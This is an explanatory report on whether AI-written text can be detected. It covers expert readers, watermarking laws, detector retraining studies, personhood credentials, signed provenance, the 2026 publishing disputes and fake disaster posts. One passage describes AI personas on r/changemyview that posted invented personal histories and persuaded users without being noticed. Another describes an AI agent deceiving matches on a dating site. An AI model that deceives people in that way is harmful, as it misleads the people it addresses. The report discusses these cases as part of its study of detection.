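Some people can identify AI-written text without software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-Pro. Four readers who rarely or never used models for writing did about as well as chance, yet were confident in their answers. Five who often used models for writing did much better, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. These five received no training or feedback.

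The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists repeatedly use "says" where a model would use "notes" or "explains". Paraphrasing didn't hide enough of these signs to fool the group.

Individual experts were less dependable. One caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-Pro, then a new model, and none of the 30 that o1-Pro had written and humanized. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 7 of 30 human articles in the humanized round. A vote cancels some of these errors, but five readers of the same article have the same evidence, so voting can't overcome the overlap between human and AI writing. The models tested are also about two years old now, and newer models overuse different words.

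### Laws that require marking

Governments can make detection easier by requiring AI companies to mark what their models produce. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by more than a year but changed the marking requirement only slightly. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones had until 2 December 2026.

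The code of practice on how to mark content is voluntary. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic has signed it.

The hidden mark doesn't always come with a label that readers can see. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark also appears in text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts, and that a publisher can run a fully AI-written article without a label. The Act requires a visible label on AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

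China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also cover text. They require a label that readers can see and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Copying the words into a new document leaves the metadata behind. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text.

Laws that require AI-generated text to carry a mark should catch a good deal of careless copying. They could also improve estimates of AI use across a corpus, since the share of texts with a valid mark is a rough minimum for the share that a model helped write. They don't help much in catching a writer who paraphrases the output or runs an open-weight model without a watermark.

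### Telling an outdated detector from a permanent failure

A detector that misses a new model's text may simply be out of date. A drop in performance would show that AI text can never be reliably identified only if it persisted after developers had trained new detectors on the new model's output.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports the most useful test so far of whether detection can keep working. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and then wrote a new one from them. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on the results and set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

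Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually worked on the next one, catching more than 85% of rewrites from 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor in the study. They caught only 27% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These were the two models whose vocabulary had shifted the most from that of their predecessors.

A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them, with a 1% false-positive rate. The difference between these rates means that the total variation distance (TV) between the rewritten and human abstracts is at least about 0.96. So the rewrites were still easy to distinguish from human prose, but older detectors had learned the wrong features.

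Keeping up with every model is still hard. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 specialised detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram had the same trouble. Version 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Newer models' rewrites weren't significantly harder to detect overall, so the results don't show a steady decline. Pangram retired that version in September 2026. The high miss rates also fit Epoch's finding that scientific prose is the hardest genre for detectors, and they shouldn't be applied to essays or news.

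Better models can improve detection too. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compared three generations of models as both writers and detectors. Performance depended more on the detector's generation than on the writer's. Text from the newest generation was somewhat harder to identify, though. Accuracy for the middle generation of detectors fell from about 62% on text from older models to 58% on text from the newest.

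A good long-running test would repeat the Nakajima and Mizuno experiment at every major release, with several kinds of detector trained on the new model's output. It should include style imitations and humanized text, because text from plain prompts is easier to detect. If the best detector's catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate kept falling from one generation to the next, even after retraining, that would be evidence of convergence. So would a steady rise in the number of words a detector needs to reach the same accuracy. If performance dipped at some releases but recovered after retraining, detection would still be working, although institutions would have weaker detection until each retraining was finished.

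The test would also need new human writing, because false-positive rates on texts from before ChatGPT can't show whether people have since started to write more like models. Researchers would have to collect new samples written under supervision every year or so and run the latest detectors on them. If the false-positive rate rose on those samples but stayed near zero on the old ones, it would mean that human writing was becoming more like the models' writing.

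## Verifying that an account belongs to a person

Suppose someone runs a thousand social media accounts and has an AI system find posts by real people that favour one political party, then repost them from every account. People wrote all the posts, so even a perfect detector of AI text would flag nothing, but readers would badly overestimate the party's support. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, use a similar example to argue that looking for AI-generated content misses part of the problem. They propose that services check that a person is behind an account, in addition to using detectors and watermarks. If detectors and watermarks permanently stopped working, services would have to use this check without them.

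Verifying that an account belongs to a person could still work if AI-written text can't be identified, because it doesn't depend on wording. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission, which was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules. If the commission had been able to limit each person to one comment, it could have ignored who or what drafted each one.

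In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many users, and the usual defences have become easy to beat. Websites long relied on CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that solves every CAPTCHA of one common type in no more attempts than a person needs. Requiring a phone number is little better, since a number that passes TikTok's sign-up check cost less than a cent in October 2026, according to *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (Novaknown, 2026).

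In 2008 Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", gatherings held at the same time where everyone who wants an online identity turns up in person and gets one token. Nobody can attend two gatherings at once to get a second token, and the organisers don't need anyone's name. In 2017 Maria Borge, Ford and colleagues used such gatherings as the basis for a cryptocurrency in which each person would have an equal share in minting coins, however much computing power they owned. They called the approach proof of personhood. The term now covers any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person who can hold only a limited number of accounts.

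Adler and colleagues took the idea beyond cryptocurrencies. Their personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a person without revealing which one. An issuer must give each person at most one credential and take steps to limit the damage from theft or transfer. The holder must appear under a different pseudonym on each service, and nobody must be able to link those pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

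### One login, step by step

The two requirements seem to conflict, since catching someone who signs up twice normally means recognising them. Cryptography gets round this.

Say a woman wants to join an anonymous forum, and her country's tax office issues credentials. She first enrols by showing that she has a tax number nobody has enrolled with before. Her phone creates a pair of keys, a secret one that never leaves the phone and a public one that the tax office adds to a list of valid keys. The office has to record that her tax number has been used, but it doesn't need to record which key is hers.

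When someone signs up to a forum, their phone can send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I hold a secret key that matches one of the public keys on a list". If the list has five million keys, each belonging to a different person, the forum's operator can tell only that the new user is one of those five million people.

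Her phone also computes a tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier, from her secret key $s$ and the name of the site:

$$t = F(s, \text{site}).$$

$F$ is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from $t$ to $s$. The same key and site always give the same tag, so if she tries to open a second account, the forum's software finds her tag already on file and refuses. On a dating site the same key gives a different tag, and nobody without her secret key can connect the two. Even the tax office can't, because it has only seen her public key. The proof must also cover the tag, or she could make up a new tag for each account.

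The tag also makes bans more effective, because a forum that blocks it keeps the person out under any new username. But a replacement credential has a new secret key and produces a new tag, so someone who claims to have lost a phone could come back with a clean record. Adler and colleagues point out that issuers who replace credentials too easily weaken their own limit, while strict issuers lock out people who really did lose a phone.

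### How an issuer avoids enrolling someone twice

The cryptography depends on the issuer being able to recognise people it has already enrolled. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, does this with a football-sized device called an Orb that photographs people's irises. Nearly everyone has an iris to scan, so this method can enrol people who have no identity documents, but they have to trust the device. Adler and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily confirm that such hardware has no back door, and publishing the designs, as World has done, only partly solves this.

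Governments keep records meant to count each person once, so an issuer can rely on a passport, a tax number or a digital identity wallet. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, and a government can withhold one.

In-person gatherings require neither biometric scans nor identity documents. The practical difficulty is that all participants have to attend at the same time, and again whenever their credentials expire. The project Idena tried an online version in which everyone took a test simultaneously.

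In social vouching, people the issuer already trusts confirm that a newcomer is real. This works quite well for showing that someone exists, but badly for showing that they haven't enrolled before. For example, a man whose colleagues and football teammates don't know each other could get each group to vouch for him under a different name. Adler and colleagues suggest adding another check, such as a biometric one, but some people will have chosen vouching to avoid biometrics.

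### What a limit costs an attacker

The limit should make fake accounts more expensive, though still possible. Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 accounts on one site and can rent a person's identity for $25. The table compares the cost of renting identities with that of buying unverified Reddit accounts at 9.3 cents each, the price Novaknown found on one marketplace in November 2026.

| Rule on the site | People the attacker must pay | Cost of 10,000 accounts |
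|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | $930 |
| Ten verified accounts per person | 1,000 | $25,000 |
| Three verified accounts per person | 3,334 | $83,350 |
| One verified account per person | 10,000 | $250,000 |

The $25 figure comes from a study that Porcelli cites, of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks. It was the median payment for tasks that included credential fraud and bypassing login checks, so it isn't a market price for personhood credentials. A government running an influence campaign could afford $250,000, but finding 10,000 willing people who would all keep quiet is harder than paying them. After each ban, the attacker would also have to recruit another person. The limit would hardly affect someone who needs only one believable account, such as a romance scammer, who would just pay the $25.

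Real identities could be much cheaper. Porcelli reports research by Ohlhaver and colleagues which found that organisers on Idena assembled hidden pools of participants who let others use their keys, with or without pay. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled about 40% of all accounts, possibly more. A real person had passed the test for each account, so control became concentrated without breaking the limit on accounts.

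Adler and colleagues reply that someone with only one credential has more to lose by selling it than someone who can easily get another, and that short expiry dates mean a buyer has to keep paying. This argument is weaker for renting than for outright sale. Because tags differ from site to site, a person who never uses a particular forum could verify an account there, hand that account to someone else and still use the credential everywhere else. Cryptographers have proposed tokens that would let a buyer steal the seller's secret, which should discourage sellers, but Porcelli notes that nobody has added this to a working system.

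### A verified person can still paste

The limit applies to accounts, so a person can still fill a verified account with AI-written text. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of someone who has an AI agent deceive matches through a verified dating profile. They respond that one fake profile does less harm than hundreds run in parallel. Porcelli's design deliberately lets a program act for a person within that person's quota, so a page that someone has vouched for may still be machine-written.

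A personhood credential provides almost no evidence of who wrote a particular text. An instructor who suspects that an essay was AI-written already knows that the student is a person. Requiring verified accounts would limit how many stories each person could submit to a magazine, but all of the stories could still be AI-written. Having people sign individual texts would not solve this problem, because a person can sign a text that AI wrote.

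A service that wants people to do their own typing would have to look for other signs of automation. Adler and colleagues mention accounts that are active at all hours. This is still detection, based on behaviour instead of wording, and an AI agent can be told to be active only during office hours.

The check is most useful where the number of people matters more than who or what wrote each message, as in polls, product ratings, public consultations and ticket sales. If a consultation allowed one comment per verified person, an official could assume that 4,000 objections came from roughly 4,000 people, even if AI had written most of them. Rented identities would still inflate the number.

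### Exclusion, surveillance and control

A service that requires a credential shuts out everyone who can't get one. Some people lack identity papers or a suitable phone. World's proof of personhood still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Adler and colleagues recommend that services accept several kinds of credential and require them only for extra features. They also argue that people will be excluded even without credentials if everyone comes to distrust strangers online. Both points are reasonable, but an optional check can become compulsory in practice. If readers filter out unverified accounts, hardly anyone will see what a person without a credential posts. Adler and colleagues expect some readers to discount posts from unverified accounts.

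The worry about surveillance is harder to judge, because it depends on what people believe about the cryptography as well as how it works. A well-designed credential gives a service nothing it could use to identify the holder, but it doesn't hide the holder's network address or stop the tracking that websites already do. People living under hostile governments may also keep quiet because they fear their credential can be linked to their posts, whether or not it can.

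Defenders of anonymous credentials can answer by comparing them with the checks that websites use now. In US states that require age checks, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that perform them. Porcelli reports that this provider often requires a face photo, a government ID and the name of the site being visited. An anonymous credential would reveal far less. This is a good argument for replacing existing identity checks, but a weaker one for adding a check to sites that have none.

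A state that issues the underlying identity can also revoke it. In Porcelli's design, revocation stops a person from getting new tokens but doesn't cancel the ones already on their device, which work until the current period ends. If a period lasted a month, a dissident's remaining tokens would work for at most a month. Adler and colleagues put more weight on having several issuers, so that a person refused by one can go to another. This only helps if services accept the alternatives and the government can't block them too. A government could, for example, keep an issuer's scanning hardware out of the country.

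Using several issuers also limits the power of any single one, but a site that accepts three issuers has to tolerate up to three accounts per person. This cuts the attacker's costs by two thirds (see the table above). Adler and colleagues consider a single worldwide issuer too powerful and unlimited credentials useless, so they settle for a small number per person.

An issuer could also add keys for people who don't exist and sell them or use them itself. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the anonymity that protects real holders would also hide fictitious ones. The proposed remedies are audits and, in Porcelli's design, a public list of trusted issuers from which a dishonest one can be removed, though nobody has settled who would keep that list.

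### A design built on Europe's identity wallets

Porcelli's Clear Human Web is a recent attempt to build such a system from existing parts, and the paper openly describes where those parts fall short. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds a set of identification data that is supposed to be unique to one person within that state.

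Once per period, a person's wallet presents this data to an issuer. The issuer checks it and signs a batch of $k$ tokens without seeing them, a technique called a blind signature. The person's browser later spends one token to open a session on a site, whose operator learns only that a trusted issuer signed it. Because the issuer never saw the token, it can't recognise it afterwards, even if the site's operator sends it a copy. If a site accepts several issuers, and issuer $i$ gives out $k_i$ tokens, the number of visitors $N$ that one person can pose as in a period satisfies

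$$N \le \sum_i k_i.$$

This requires every issuer to be honest and each person to be known to an issuer under only one pseudonym. Current wallets don't enforce the second condition. The wallet creates the pseudonym, and the user can delete it and create another. Anyone willing to repeat the identity check can therefore collect $k$ more tokens each time. Porcelli says that the limit therefore applies to pseudonyms, and will apply to people only when wallets change. The EU's technical framework lists the necessary feature as a requirement, but the current design doesn't support it.

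The tokens also lack the lasting, site-specific tag of Adler's design, so a site can block programs that nobody vouches for but can't recognise a visitor it has banned. Porcelli concludes that comments, edits and votes would need such a tag, but no wallet yet has the necessary cryptography. For now the design is better suited to blocking undeclared crawlers than to moderating comments.

### What services have deployed

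World is the largest attempt so far to verify people at scale. *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) reported the company's count of about 17.9 million people in April 2026, including roughly 1.1 million in North America. In July, Eightco (2026), an investor in World, reported that more than 39 million people had joined and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million. The larger figure includes app users whose irises have never been scanned, so only the smaller one is relevant to proof of personhood. A North American forum that accepted only World ID would exclude more than 99% of the population.

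World's partners are mostly using it for particular tasks. Tinder is expanding a pilot from Japan to the US that lets users verify that a real person is behind a profile, and the software companies Okta and Vercel are working on tools to confirm that a person approved an AI agent's action. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, adopted the technology in October. On Zoom, a blue badge marks a participant as human and as the person they claim to be. Confirming identity goes beyond a personhood credential, which deliberately leaves out who someone is. It makes sense on a call where an impostor might ask for a bank transfer, but would be unwelcome on an anonymous forum.

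World says it encrypts the iris data so that the company can't read it, and that anyone can audit its open-source code. But Adler and colleagues record that several governments investigated or restricted its data collection on the grounds that it broke local law, and that some later lifted their bans. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks* reported that legal challenges were continuing in January 2025. Altman's two roles add to the unease, since he runs a company whose models make it harder to distinguish people from machines and co-founded another that sells a way to tell them apart. Several of Adler's co-authors also worked at OpenAI, though their paper states that it doesn't endorse World ID.

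Since March 2026, Reddit has used a much lighter check, asking accounts to prove that a person is behind them only if they look automated, for example because they post too quickly. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that this would be rare, that people could pass with Face ID or a passkey, and that Reddit was still considering World ID. Novaknown's November article lists World ID as an accepted method, so Reddit may have added it by then. Reddit doesn't forbid posts written with AI, although moderators of individual communities can.

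A passkey shows that someone unlocked a device. It is good for privacy and may stop a bot that runs unattended, but one person can unlock devices for many accounts. Reddit's check therefore lacks the limit on accounts per person that made fake accounts expensive in the illustration above.

Before Reddit's new rules, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI personas on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The personas posted 1,783 comments over about four months, and some claimed invented histories, such as surviving rape. Replies tailored to the reader's background changed minds 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for human commenters, and the people arguing with the personas reportedly didn't notice they were AI. Novaknown argues that these accounts would have passed Reddit's check because a researcher was behind each one. A strict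 limit of one account per person would have allowed each researcher only one persona, unless the team rented more accounts, but it wouldn't have exposed the invented histories.

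## Signing texts and recording how they were written

A verified account shows that a person is behind it, but not where a particular text came from. Some people therefore argue that writers should supply that evidence by signing their work and keeping records of how they wrote it. Writers can collect this evidence as they work, even if readers can never tell the source from the finished text. Readers would then treat text without it as being of unknown origin, rather than assume that a model wrote it.

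### What a digital signature establishes

Suppose a columnist wants readers to be able to check that an article is hers. Her software first runs the text through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size, called its fingerprint. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

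She also has a private key and a matching public one. Her software combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, but not to make a new one.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the arithmetic. Say her public key is the pair 3 and 33, her private key is 7, and the article's fingerprint is 4. Her signature $s$ is the remainder on dividing $4^7$ by 33:

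$$s = 4^7 \bmod 33 = 16.$$

A reader's software computes $16^3 \bmod 33$, gets 4, and compares it with the fingerprint of the article on the screen. If someone has changed a word and the fingerprint is now 5, the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real RSA keys have hundreds of digits.

A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these words. The reader still has to know that the key is the columnist's, perhaps because her newspaper lists it. The signature alone doesn't prove a date, since she can set her computer's clock to any date. For evidence of the date, she can send the text's fingerprint to a trusted timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result with its own key. The timestamp shows that the text existed by then, but not when she wrote it.

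The columnist could still have signed a model's draft, so her signature is much better evidence that a column isn't an impersonation than that she wrote it herself. If someone has a model imitate her style and circulates a fake column, it won't carry her signature, and readers can check for one without knowing how the text was written.

A timestamp can help with authorship in one case. A text with a trusted timestamp from before November 2022 can't have come from ChatGPT. Hardly any writers thought to get one at the time, and it's too late to get one now.

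### Why signed records get lost

The best-known standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software that follows the standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. The manifest can record which program made the file, how it was later edited and whether a generative model was involved. It also contains a fingerprint of the content, which won't match if someone moves the manifest to a different file.

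This suits photos and videos, which people usually pass on as files. Text is harder because people copy the words without the file. A PDF can carry a manifest, but pasting a paragraph from it into an email leaves the manifest behind. Recent versions of the standard let software hide a manifest in plain text as invisible characters. These can survive copying, but some websites and editors strip them, and retyping always loses them. Copying only half of an article also breaks the match with the fingerprint, even though every copied word is genuine.

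A newspaper can avoid some of this by keeping the signed original at a public address where readers can compare it with a copy, but most student essays and private letters have no public original.

A missing manifest is almost no evidence of where a text came from. A manifest that reports no AI use can also be wrong, because the software records only part of the writing process. A word processor, for example, can't detect whether the person typing is copying from a chatbot on her phone.

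### Records of the writing process

Unlike a signature, a process record documents how a text was written. The kinds in common use differ a lot in what a determined cheat would have to fake. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Record | What a cheat would have to do |
|---|---|
| Notes and saved drafts | Ask a model for rough versions and set the file dates on their own computer |
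| Version history in an online editor | Build the text up over days or weeks, because the dates come from the service's clock |
| Keystroke log or authorship tracker | Imitate the pauses, deletions and changes of mind of someone composing |
| Supervised session on locked-down software | Get a model's help past the software and whoever is watching |

Authorship trackers, such as Grammarly's, sort a document into typed, pasted and AI-generated passages. They record only what happens inside the program, so they would label words that someone retypes from another screen as ordinary typing. Even the more detailed editor that Dycke and colleagues built has this limitation.

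Supervised writing is the hardest to fake, but a novelist who works for three years at a kitchen table can't use it.

### Typing out a model's words

The main objection to process records is that a person can type out AI-written text. At 40 words a minute, a 1,500-word essay takes about 38 minutes and a 90,000-word novel about 38 hours. Typing steadily from start to finish may look suspicious in the log, since people usually pause and revise as they write. But a cheat could ask the model for plausible false starts and revisions and type those too.

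Defenders of process records reply that these records only need to make cheating laborious enough to put most people off. A student who turns to a chatbot the night before a deadline can't produce a version history that began two weeks earlier. Many people cheat because it is quick, and spending an evening typing fake revisions uses up some of the time they saved.

This reply is reasonable for coursework but weak where the rewards are large. A big publishing advance is worth a week of typing. Faking a log will also probably get easier, because a program can send keystrokes to an editor with human-looking pauses while nobody is at the keyboard. Schools could still use process records to deter casual cheating, but they would be unwise to treat a clean log as proof that a student wrote the essay.

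### Labels that rest on a promise

Some organisations ask for even less evidence. The Authors Guild, a US writers' association, runs a "Human Authored" certification that lets authors put a mark on a book based only on their own declaration that a person wrote its text. The certification allows minor help such as spell-checking.

In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, the publishing commentator Jane Friedman put several objections to the Guild. Some writers thought AI-created books should carry the label instead. Another objection was that readers might assume every unmarked book was AI-written. Mary Rasenberger replied for the Guild that it had created the program because its members asked for it. Friedman had also argued that an award's ban on AI isn't a real policy unless the organisers enforce it with detection tools. If those tools permanently stopped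 working, all such bans and labels would depend on writers' honesty.

Promises still have some force. An author who signs a false declaration risks a lawsuit and a ruined reputation if a collaborator talks or chat logs leak. The risk is much smaller for someone with disposable names. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a romance writer known as Coral Hart says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, and she advises other authors not to disclose their AI use. (Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in these stories.)

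### The publishing disputes of 2026

Several authors accused of using AI in 2026 offered drafts and notes in their defence, so their cases show how persuasive such records are in practice.

Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Dallas, lost a two-book deal with Minotaur Books in July. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that he was accused of using AI to write parts of his crime novel and that he said he was innocent. His agent, Marc Gerald, told the trade magazine *The Bookseller* that Falade had given conflicting answers about his use of AI after another editor raised concerns. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes an email in which Gerald told publishers he was "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion."

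Falade said he had time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). These statements don't establish whether AI wrote any of it. The agent withdrew the novel because he could no longer vouch for its history, which requires less evidence than finding that a model wrote it.

In September, an anonymous social media account called "Balance ton Claude" alleged that excerpts of *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, were almost entirely AI-written. The account relied on the detector Pangram, according to Glorieux-Stryckman's *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026). On 25 September the novel was removed from the selection for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize. Orélien also faced accusations of plagiarism by then, according to Boursorama's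 *Thélyson Orélien sorti de la sélection du Goncourt* (2026), so the removal doesn't show how much the AI allegation counted.

Orélien denied that AI had written any part of the book, which he said he had begun in 2017, according to Global News' *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations*. He admitted to plagiarism in earlier writings. *Utilisation de l'IA* (Fragasso-Marquis, 2026) reports that his Quebec publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, condemned the plagiarism but acknowledged on 14 October that it had no proof about the use of AI. Boréal had been helping him gather evidence of how he wrote the novel. Three days later, The Canadian Press' *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (2026) reported that he had decided to stop.

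On 21 October, Boréal cut ties with Orélien. *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (Bossa, 2026) reports that the publisher cited an external analysis and traces of AI tags in the metadata of some working documents. Boréal said the analysis indicated that AI had been used to write the book. It also said Orélien had assured it that he never used AI. The same day, Orélien acknowledged using AI, but only for "research".

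His admission contradicts the assurance Boréal says he gave, but it doesn't settle who wrote the novel's sentences. *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score* (Legouge, 2026) points out that the traces don't show what the AI did. Pasting a chatbot's answer to a factual question into a working file might leave much the same tags as pasting in a scene. Boréal said it couldn't establish exactly how AI was used and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026). The German publisher Rowohlt later cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed use of generative AI.

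In November, the agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, after a UK publisher ran it through Pangram. In a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted, O'Keefe confirmed that Mertens had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans, and that when O'Keefe took her on, Mertens had categorically denied using AI. O'Keefe still wrote that there was now "a significant question-mark over the novel".

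Mertens denies the allegation and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the book herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that she is taking legal advice, and that the deals now falling through reportedly include one for two books in Germany. Neither the drafts nor the flag establishes whether she used AI. Pangram has rarely flagged human prose in tests, though most of those tests used writing from before ChatGPT.

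### Friedman's case against drafts

Many writers were outraged that a detector's score could outweigh eleven drafts. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, argues that they imagine only someone who types a prompt and submits the novel that comes out, and who would have no drafts to show. But a writer who is stuck can also give a model all her notes and old drafts and ask it to fix a plot hole, improve the pacing or find a better ending. The more material she has, the more useful the model's help will be. One would therefore expect a writer who used AI heavily in revision to have real drafts.

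Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that an author wrote a novel unaided or had a model revise it heavily. If 90% of unaided authors could produce convincing drafts and 80% of the others could too, then seeing the drafts lowers the probability of AI revision from 50% to only

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.9} \approx 47\%.$$

If the alternative were a novel generated from a single prompt, and only 10% of people who did that could produce convincing drafts, the same evidence would lower the probability of AI use from 50% to 10%. So drafts can be good evidence that AI didn't generate the whole text, but they are nearly useless for ruling out AI revision. Models also make fake drafts easier to produce, which would raise the 10% figure.

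Friedman concludes that writers gain nothing by making a special effort to record how they write. She adds that early drafts may have hurt Orélien, since Boréal found its evidence in them. Traces of a chatbot in a working file can expose AI use that a writer has denied, but a file without traces doesn't prove that no AI was involved, because a careful person can delete the traces or work on another device.

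Her argument is strongest against a folder of separate drafts. A continuous log of every edit would show whether a chapter changed gradually or was added all at once, and such a log is harder to fake. But few authors keep one, and it would not reveal AI-written text that an author had retyped.

Friedman also trusts a detector, Pangram, to show an editor which passages to ask about, though she wonders whether it will keep up with sophisticated AI use. If every detector failed permanently, publishers could no longer use one to decide whose drafts to request. They could demand records from every author, or only from those who aroused suspicion, or go back to taking authors at their word.

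### Writers without records or names

Demanding records from everyone would be hardest on honest writers whose working habits leave poor records. Someone who saves over the same file each day has only the final version. A novelist who drafts in longhand and then types up the pages produces a keystroke log that looks like someone copying a finished text. Dictation software can insert whole sentences at a time, so a disabled writer who relies on it might appear to be pasting text. Anyone whose laptop dies could lose both the book and the evidence of how it was written. Most of these people never expected to have to prove their authorship, and they can't create a trustworthy record afterwards.

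Another problem is that publishers may ask only some authors to prove how they wrote their books. The novelist Vanessa Riley complains that authors such as Stephen Marche, who has spoken openly about using AI, have kept their contracts without having to produce years of drafts and notebooks. His case differs from the disputes above, in which the authors denied using AI. But Riley still identifies a risk, because an editor with no reliable test would have to decide whom to doubt on some other basis.

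A detailed record of how a text was written can reveal an anonymous author's identity. Drafts may contain names and places the writer later removed, file metadata may include a username, and typing rhythm can help identify a person. A whistleblower who published a full edit history to show that no model wrote her account could reveal her identity to her employer.

She could sign with a key that isn't linked to her name. Readers would then know that the same key-holder approved each of her posts, and a personhood credential could also show that the holder is a real person. Neither would show that she wrote the text. To offer evidence of that without publicly identifying herself, she would have to show her drafts to someone she trusts, such as a journalist, and readers would have to take that person's word for it.

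## Judging text without knowing who wrote it

Identity checks, signatures and drafts are meant to provide some evidence of where a text came from. Some people instead want platforms and editors to check whether a text is true, useful and permitted, and to hold whoever publishes it responsible, whether or not a model wrote it.

Suppose a post during a flood gives the address of a family trapped on a roof. A false address would send a rescue boat to the wrong street, whether a prankster or a model invented it. But a filter against AI text could hide a real address from rescuers just because the family used a chatbot to translate their message.

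A ban on AI text that nobody can enforce also mainly disadvantages honest people. Say a magazine bans AI help, and 30 of its 100 regular writers would like to use it. Ten of them lie and keep whatever advantage AI gives them, so the ban disadvantages only the twenty who obey. It still keeps those twenty from using AI, which matters to an editor who values human writing for its own sake but doesn't help one who only wants good stories.

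The EU's labelling exemption for text under editorial responsibility already goes some way towards this view.

Judging a text only by its content works badly when its value depends on who wrote it. On r/changemyview, for example, a moderator who checked only the quality of the arguments would not have learned that some of the AI personas' histories were invented. Readers may also value a cover letter or condolence note partly as a sign of effort, which its wording alone can't prove.

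### Detectors and disaster posts

Emergency services can search social media for calls for help, as researchers did with posts from Hurricane Harvey. A batch of fake posts could therefore send boats and medical teams to an emergency that doesn't exist. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested whether detectors could filter out such posts.

The researchers started with 3,000 real posts from nine disasters. A small open model corrected the spelling and grammar of each one. A fine-tuned copy of that model then wrote a new post from a list of the original's facts, and a fourth version of the post added fear, sadness, anger or hope. The researchers counted the original and corrected posts as human and the other two versions as AI.

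In Zhou and Zhan's tests, fourteen combinations of detection method and language model had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.52, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With cut-offs meant to flag 5% of human posts, the best combination flagged a higher share of human posts (5.5%) than of AI posts (3.6%).

OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, seemed to improve a lot when Zhou and Zhan retrained its final layer on posts from other disasters. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.82. To check what it might have learned, they compared it with a crude classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length and hashtags. The crude classifier scored 0.78 at separating the original human posts from the factual AI ones, and the retrained detector scored 0.73.

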